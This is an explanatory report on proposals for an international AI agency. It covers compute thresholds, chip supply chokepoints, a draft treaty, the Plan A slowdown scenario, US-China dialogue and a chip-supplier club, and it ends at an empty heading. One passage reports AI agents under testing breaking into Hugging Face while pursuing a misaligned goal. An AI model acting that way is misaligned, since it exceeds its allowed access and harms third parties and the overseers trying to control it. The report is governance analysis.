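# An International Agency for Advanced AI: Proposed Designs and Which States and Firms Must Join

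## What an international AI agency could do and why membership matters

An international AI agency would be a standing body, created by agreement among states, with some responsibility for the most capable AI systems. Proposals differ on nearly everything else. Some describe an office that writes reports, others an inspectorate with the right to enter data centres. No international body can yet inspect or limit the development of AI, but governments have started to ask for something similar. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) The signatories want UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together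 when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree on a framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The United States and China did not sign the September call, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) pointed out. Together, the two countries have most of the leading developers and most of the computing power that an agency would have to deal with. Which states and firms must join for an agency to have any effect depends a good deal on what the agency has to do.

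### Five jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and nine others from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, is an early catalogue of eight functions, grouped into four imagined institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced systems and spread access to them, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety work. The paper treats agreements to restrict development only as a distant prospect, but others have since drafted such agreements, so limits now need their own category. Five functions are enough for discussing membership: building scientific consensus, setting standards, inspecting, limiting development, and developing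 or distributing AI jointly.

**Building consensus.** The usual model for this role is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and leaves policy to governments. The UN already has a counterpart for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions and presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. In September the panel published a brief on AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own. It did so in response to a break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI had been testing. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal,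 the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, according to *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026). The panel can publish such a finding, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. It also has less research to draw on than the IPCC, which used some 14,000 papers in a recent assessment, according to Ho and colleagues.

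**Setting standards.** The usual example is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose members agree on safety rules and then apply them through national law. The closest recent equivalent in AI is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available on the Dutch government's site, Government.nl. Nine states and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They agreed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. National authorities remain responsible for oversight. The US government did not sign, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all have their headquarters in the United States, did. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are also absent.

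**Inspecting.** An agency could check whether members do what they promised. Ho and colleagues describe a range of ways to do this. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter option is for an organisation to examine whether a state's regulation is good enough, as ICAO does for aviation and the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. In the most intrusive, inspectors would detect large data centres and visit them. More intrusive methods are harder to agree on, since states fear both that rivals will cheat and that inspectors will take secrets home.

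**Limiting development.** A limit can be a cap on size, a ban or a speed restriction. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raises the possibility of a speed restriction, with the leading efforts agreeing to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. A far stricter scheme is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would require monitoring of chip production, from memory and silicon through to server assembly. A particular concern is that a state could join, build up a chip industry as a member and then withdraw. The draft argues that selling chips to such a state would do less lasting damage than letting it build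 factories, because chips go out of use within a few years while a factory keeps making new ones.

**Developing or distributing AI jointly.** Governments could build AI together, as they do physics research at CERN, or buy access for countries that cannot afford it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed a modest version, in which governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly support regional pools of graphics processors (the chips on which most AI runs). An agency can also offer access as a reward for joining and accepting its rules. But a general-purpose model useful enough to attract members may also be too dangerous to distribute widely, a problem Ho and colleagues discuss at some length.

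### Why people speak of an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took hold in the spring of 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far beyond human ability. Within weeks Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, as VOA reported. Altman made the comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). The comparison appeals because nuclear power is the familiar example of a technology with large benefits and catastrophic risks, and because both technologies depend on a scarce physical input that an inspector can count. The IAEA dates from 1957 and, by its own account, has a double mission to promote and control the atom. States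 declare what nuclear material they hold, where it is and what it is for. The agency checks those declarations through inspections and continuous monitoring to make sure that nobody diverts peaceful material to weapons, and its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. It does not license reactors or cap the size of a civilian programme. Strictly speaking, an "IAEA for AI" would therefore only inspect, although people often use the phrase for bodies that would also impose limits.

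Inspection of this kind needs the continuing consent of the state concerned, and a state can refuse it while remaining a member of the agency. In June 2025, days before Israel began bombing Iran, the IAEA warned that Iran was violating its non-proliferation commitments, according to UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025). In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its General Conference that he had withdrawn his inspectors. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, they had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months, Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reports.

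Less than a year after OpenAI's proposal, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single AI institution had faded and that many observers expected several overlapping ones. The calls of late 2026 have revived the idea of a single agency but have not settled what it would do.

### Compute, training runs and thresholds

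An AI inspectorate would mostly measure compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the model text or other data and corrects the parameters after each batch, repeating this for weeks or months. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

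There are two ways to estimate that total. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts often use as a unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other estimate starts from the model and uses a standard rule of thumb that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training data. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the two estimates should agree, an inspector could check what a developer declares about a model against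 what the developer's chips could have done in the time.

A compute threshold is the level above which an agency's rules apply. It can be set for a training run, as in the EU's AI Act, which in 2024 set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. It can also be set for a cluster, a group of chips wired to work together. The cluster of 10,000 H100s above would pass the EU's threshold in about 29 days, and one of 1,000 chips would take about 290 days. In its proposal, OpenAI stressed that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits.

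Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. The September call refers to capability thresholds, which fit the danger better. But nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until it has been trained and tested, whereas a developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that pace, a run that costs $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. Cheaper chips account for part of the fall and better algorithms for the rest. The better algorithms undermine a threshold counted in FLOP because they let a developer reach the same capability while staying below it. Any agency that relies on such a threshold would have to keep lowering it,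 which would bring more states and firms within its scope.

An agency would also have to decide what to monitor. Large data centres are conspicuous, but a state could build one in secret or spread a training run over several sites. For agreements between states that distrust each other, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore favours tracking AI chips, which are made at fewer than 20 fabrication plants, from the point of production.

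### How an AI chip is made

Chip production starts with design. Engineers lay out a processor's circuits using specialised software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens. The main chip designers are also American. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leader, followed by AMD and Broadcom. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres with help from outside partners, including Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip. Most of these companies own no chip factories.

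To print such a design on silicon, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. Factories buy other equipment from firms such as Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A stage of production like this one, with so few suppliers that they can deny the product to others, is a chokepoint. Governments have already used such chokepoints. By 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all had export controls that kept certain chips or chipmaking equipment from China.

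Fabrication takes place mainly in Taiwan, at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes processors to other firms' designs. Samsung in South Korea also runs advanced plants. These plants produce the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic.

Without fast memory, a logic die would spend much of its time waiting for data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. The three companies that make it are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Another step, advanced packaging, joins logic and memory in a single unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI counts logic wafers, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, so a country that masters only one of them still cannot make a frontier chip alone.

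Finally, manufacturers mount the finished chips on boards and in racks, with much of this work done in Taiwan and some in Mexico. They then ship them to data centres, whose owners are mostly large American cloud and technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. China has its own version of nearly the whole chain. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC fabricates them, and the country is strong in older kinds of chip, assembly and cloud services. It remains constrained at several advanced stages, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

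The states that control the chokepoints in this supply chain are mostly not the ones with the most chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow the growth of other countries' compute, but they have no direct say over the chips already running in American and Chinese data centres. Much of the disagreement over membership is about whether an agency first needs power over the supply of new chips or over the chips already in use.

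### What an absent state costs

A scientific panel loses little when a state doesn't join. It may have less data and less authority with that state's government, but its findings are just as true and anyone can read them. Standards suffer more, because developers then face different rules in different places. Members can respond by refusing products from countries that fall short, just as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. In a scheme that distributes AI, the absent state itself bears most of the loss.

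With limits on development, the position is reversed. If members hold back and one capable state (a hold-out) does not, the members give up the benefits of development and the dangerous system may appear anyway. The hold-out doesn't need as many chips as the members. With a tenth of the hardware in the example above, it could finish the same training run in 1,000 days instead of 100, and sooner with better algorithms. It might also attract developers who want to escape the rules, which is known as leakage. Members can foresee this, so the prospect of a hold-out may stop them from accepting limits in the first place. Inspection falls somewhere in between, because it can reassure members about one another but yields no information about a country that inspectors cannot enter.

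Ho and colleagues warn that wide membership slows decisions in a fast-moving field, and that a small club of like-minded states, though quicker, may find it harder to enlist others later. Governments are trying groups of several sizes. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance seated all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026. That month, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. By then, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, had 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. None of the three inspects or limits AI development.

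On who must join an agency that would do more, there are six main views:

- The United States and China must come to terms first, because no limit can hold without both of them.
- The states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment should form a club and make access to their products conditional on its rules.
- Every state should be able to join from the start, since all of them bear the risks and an agency of the few would lack legitimacy.
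- Willing states should begin without the largest powers, and build an institution that the others can enter later.
- The firms that train frontier models and own the data centres must be bound directly, whatever their governments sign.
- No new agency should be created, either because existing bodies and looser arrangements can do the work or because formal global governance is itself undesirable. The United States leans towards the second reason: it endorsed a nonbinding declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 while still opposing formal structures, as Brookings (2026) observed.

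## The view that the United States and China must come first

If one country stopped developing frontier AI, another would eventually catch up and continue. The case for starting with the United States and China rests largely on how long that would take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three co-authors, roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It estimates that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years. That might be enough time to bring in everyone else, whereas six months is too short to negotiate a treaty and recruit inspectors.

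The estimates reflect how well each country's models performed in 2025. They cover only the time a rival would need to reach that year's frontier, and according to the paper, nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition led by both powers could attract nearly all other states and put enough pressure on the rest to keep their AI projects from becoming a threat. Two governments can also change the rules faster than dozens can. Nuclear history gives some support to starting with the two powers. In 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and tested a bomb. The world has lived with those exceptions, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as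 Scher and colleagues believe, even one exception to an AI treaty would be too dangerous. They therefore see a pact between the two powers as the start of an agreement that must eventually cover every country.

### A treaty run by two governments

The draft creates two bodies. An Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspicious sites. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and classifying research, under a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. The council begins with two members, the United States and China. It acts only when both agree, and either can veto what the technical body does. In an emergency the Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Amendments require only the council's consensus.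 Other parties may suggest them, but the council can ignore the suggestions.

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles covers how those other parties would join or how the treaty would enter into force. The draft therefore lacks a minimum participation clause, which would delay the treaty's start until a set list of states had ratified it. Such a clause would be the obvious way to ensure that neither the United States nor China was bound without the other. Scher and colleagues rely on inducements instead. Only members may own large numbers of AI chips or the factories that make them, and members may also receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that still refuse to join may face sanctions. The draft also has no set procedure for adding seats to the council, though Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or "specific leverage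 over AI development" might gain seats through negotiation.

The main limits apply to the size of training runs and of chip clusters. The authors call the numbers their best guesses.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
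| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping chips together or networked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

A ban at 10^24 FLOP is severe. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach it in less than three days. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than this. People could keep using those models, but the separate limit on further training would prevent anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the frontier to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

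The cluster limit follows from the training limits. At a low numerical precision, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, at half their top speed, give:

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore enter the middle band by accident, but reaching the prohibited one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, since intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

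A developer in the middle band must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it will use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars, from these rules and even from the ban.

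**Chips.** Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and place it in a declared facility. That deadline looks optimistic, because an appendix to the draft allows 100 days for clusters of more than 100 chips and two years for the smallest. Each party would also give the technical body a register of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. New chips would be tracked from the factory, and any plant that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making them. The council could cap the number produced each year to prevent members from building up a stockpile to use after leaving.

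Limits on hardware would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many sites, and into more efficient chips and ways of making them. It does not restrict work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because the leading companies together employ only around 5,000 technical staff.

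**Outsiders.** Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to a state that stayed out. Its companies could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where monitors would watch how they used it, though members could close that route too if necessary. If an outsider appeared to be building superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any member could take such action on credible evidence without asking the council first. The council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The same article applies to members that break the rules.

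A state could withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, wording taken from arms control treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to protective action afterwards. These terms would strongly constrain a small country, but it is hard to see who could impose them on the United States or China, each of which has nuclear weapons and half the votes on the council. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the text, including switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips.

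### Slowing down instead of stopping

A second plan also begins with Washington and Beijing but lets development continue. In July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four colleagues (2026) published a long scenario called Plan A in *AI 2040*. They stress that it is a recommendation, not a forecast. All six belong to or worked with the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that ended badly. In Plan A, the two governments make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence is put off from 2030 to 2040.

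According to a summary of the deal by the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and then suspend all new training runs while they negotiate. Training resumes once the leading companies have agreed to publish their research, and progress then continues at something closer to its historical pace. The deal prohibits an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow.

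In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that publication makes dangerous practices easier to spot and helps safety researchers everywhere. It also allows companies in other countries to catch up, so that no single firm or government gains an overwhelming lead. Conversations with customers would stay private. The deal would start with two countries but is meant to include every state that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others could verify what those companies are doing.

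Kokotajlo's team therefore wants to publish research on better algorithms under Plan A, while Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to stop it. The reason is that they disagree about whether AI can help make AI safe. In Plan A, AI systems that outperform the best human experts arrive in the mid-2030s, and governments then halt further progress while vast numbers of those systems work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it alone in a decade. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems for this research an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be misaligned themselves. They would keep their own halt in place for decades if necessary.

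A long slowdown could make a later race more dangerous, because data centres keep multiplying while the deal lasts. If the deal collapsed after some years, each side could have ten or even a hundred times the compute it started with. With a hundredfold increase, a training run that once took 100 days could in principle take one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without a deal loses little if the race resumes at a higher speed. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, could find that a failed Plan A had caused one.

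The remedy in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear strategy. Each side builds its new data centres so that the other can destroy them. It might give its rival control of a kill switch or build in a third country. Kokotajlo's example is American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could wreck the machines without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war. If the deal breaks down, both sides lose the compute they have added since it began and return to roughly where they were.

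Hardware is easier to return to its earlier level than research, because what companies have published stays published. A renewed race would therefore combine the old quantity of chips with much better algorithms. Using the switches would also do more damage as economies came to depend on the new data centres. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work. The greater damage might strengthen the deterrent, as it does with nuclear weapons, but it would make a false alarm disastrous. Plan A does not claim that its proposal is safe or likely. It puts the chance of the proposal, or something like it, happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

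### What the two governments have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. By September, worries about catastrophic risk had moved AI to the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month's meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people likened to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

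The governments announced the result separately and in different words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements, reported that the text from China's State Council refers to an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

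Expectations for that exchange were modest. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

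The clearest result from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as Bessent described it afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the two countries' 2024 understanding on AI and the control of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety management, but Bessent mentioned only the military rule and unspecified "other safeguards". Trump and Xi still disagreed about regulation in general. Trump warned in Shenzhen that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet again at the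 G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of this amounts to an agency, which would have its own staff and budget, and a mandate that continued between summits and through changes of president. A dialogue is a series of meetings between officials who answer to their own governments. It cannot send anyone into a data centre or rule that a country has broken a promise, and it ends when one side stops attending. The incident channel carries only what a government decides to report.

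A dialogue can still prepare the way for one. In an appendix to the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues illustrate a possible route in stages. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible development. The second adds secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems and the location of data centres, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only in the third. The agreements of 2026 cover part of the first stage and the easiest item in the second. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has suggested that, as a next step, the United States use the existing dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

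### Objections to a two-country start

Many governments would resent the draft treaty's division of power. For example, a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for more than about a week would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Brazil would have no vote on the threshold that triggers this requirement, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned about the project with the American and Chinese governments.

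Scher and colleagues reply that the two powers will have an outsized say whatever a treaty provides, because they already lead the field. Without any agreement, they argue, control over superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company, which would be worse for Brazil than a council of two. Requiring consensus also gives some protection, since neither power could loosen the limits alone for its own benefit. These are reasonable arguments for preferring the treaty to an unregulated race, but they do not show why the two founders should keep all the votes once a hundred other states have accepted the same restrictions. Plan A offers other countries more, because it leaves regulation to each country and allows foreign companies to catch up, but outsiders would still be joining a deal that two governments had written.

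The next objection is that the two governments do not trust each other enough to do any of this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of an already fragile détente.

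Supporters answer that arms control has always been for adversaries. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while each watched the other by satellite, and the draft treaty copies this by letting the two powers run their own verification alongside the technical body's. But an inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of every council member, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The treaty would therefore be easier to enforce on other states than on its two founders. If one founder suspected the other of cheating, it would have to rely on its own intelligence and then on sanctions, withdrawal or force.

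The American government's wish to stay ahead may be a bigger obstacle than distrust, since a government can negotiate with a rival it distrusts if it wants what the agreement would bring. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They believe that leaders would accept this loss if they understood the danger, but nothing the two governments did in 2026 shows that they have come to share that view. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of steps. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers build largely on American advances. If he is right, the United States could take the first step without trusting China, but it would risk losing its lead, since the six-month estimate suggests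 that China might need little time to draw level.

The last objection is that the places that host the chip factories or supply their machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, have no seat on the draft treaty's initial council. New chips could not be tracked without their cooperation. That cooperation would be a lot to ask for without offering them a seat, especially when the treaty could also cap the output of their most valuable industry.

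One answer is that the United States already has influence over these suppliers, as the Dutch and Japanese export controls show. Another is to include them from the beginning, as Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In his plan, the United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing would negotiate the agreement together and create an agency similar to the IAEA. Members would hold their hardware suppliers to common rules and restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay out. The founding group would still be small, and it would control the supply of new chips as well as most of the existing ones. Taiwan clearly qualifies as a host of advanced chip manufacturing, but China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. The Netherlands makes the essential machines but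 no frontier chips, so its place would depend on how broadly the founders defined manufacturing.

Even so, the suppliers' leverage is limited, which strengthens the case for starting with the two powers. Suppliers can withhold only future chips, while Scher and colleagues insist that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, including those already installed. The leverage is also weaker against China than against most countries. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips available to them under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the suppliers could still slow China down for some time, but a threat to withhold chips would weaken as China made more of its own.

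## The view that chip-supplying states should form a club

A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying new chips, and nearly all of the best ones depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five states allowed sales only to countries that regulate advanced AI to a common standard, any country that wanted the chips would have a strong reason to adopt that standard. They could do this before the United States and China trust each other, though their leverage may not last.

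Belfield (2024), a Cambridge researcher, gives the most detailed version of this idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He first argues that few parties would have to agree, because many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In an earlier study, Belfield and his co-authors also estimated that the chips in question make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would hardly affect makers of phones or cars.

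Chips are also hard to stockpile, because each generation is soon out of date. Belfield thought that the largest training runs could grow from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023, to 2 × 10^29 by 2030. That is a factor of 10,000 in seven years, and the yearly growth is the seventh root of it:

10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7

Suppose a country started level with the frontier and then could buy no more chips. In the same training time, its largest possible run would be about a quarter of the frontier size after one year, a fourteenth after two and a fiftieth after three. Its companies would want to buy chips again long before the three years were up.

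The suppliers would have their own reasons to keep to the deal. A government that makes its developers test their models doesn't want those developers to lose business to a country with no rules. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why anyone would sell it chips that undercut their own regulation.

### An agency with a chip agreement behind it

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write standards and check whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. He models the arrangement on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose third article places restrictions on exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

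The United Arab Emirates, for example, imports many AI chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when Belfield wrote. To qualify, it would first need a law covering training runs above a threshold, which he puts at about 10^26 FLOP. A developer planning such a run would have to notify the regulator, submit a risk assessment, protect the model against theft and let outsiders test it. Owners of large data centres would have to report the centres and, later, how customers used them. The agency would then compare the law and its enforcement with the international standard. If they met the standard, Nvidia could export chips to the country. If officials later let a developer skip the tests, members could stop sales until the country complied again.

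The agency would also promote AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear power, by helping members train specialists and build computing infrastructure. It would not try to limit frontier development itself. Belfield's scheme has no equivalent of the ban at 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and it would do little to satisfy someone who thinks even a well-regulated developer should not build superintelligence.

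Most of the agency's parts already existed in some form in 2024. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would pool their results and agree on good practice, which governments would turn into standards at the regular AI summits. Monitoring would begin with checks that companies had published the safety policies they promised, then extend to remote monitoring of chips, and only at the end would auditors enter data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model agreement on inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would settle its own in 2040.

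The chip agreement would also grow in stages. Companies would report each transfer of advanced chips to a registry, which could start with just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Every chip would have its own ID and a recorded chain of custody. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, its last registered holder would be accountable. Random audits would check the registry's accuracy.

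Manufacturers could then build controls into the chips. One is a location check, in which a server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 8,000 kilometres further away than its owner claimed would take about 80 milliseconds longer. Another limits how fast chips can exchange data, which makes it hard to join them into a large cluster. The most drastic control would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving a signed licence.

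Members would refuse chips to uncertified countries only in the last stage. Until then, the suppliers would mainly be trying to stop chip smuggling, which they already want to do, and they could decide later whether to attach safety conditions. This makes the plan easier to start than a treaty, but governments could also build the whole tracking system and never use it for safety.

Belfield thinks the agency would benefit from including China, because members will not want to follow rules that a competitor ignores. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because the United States and China are rivals, China objects to the export controls, and the West fears espionage. China could still earn certification in principle, but an agency made up of its rivals would decide whether it qualified.

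### Chips for Peace and jurisdictional certification

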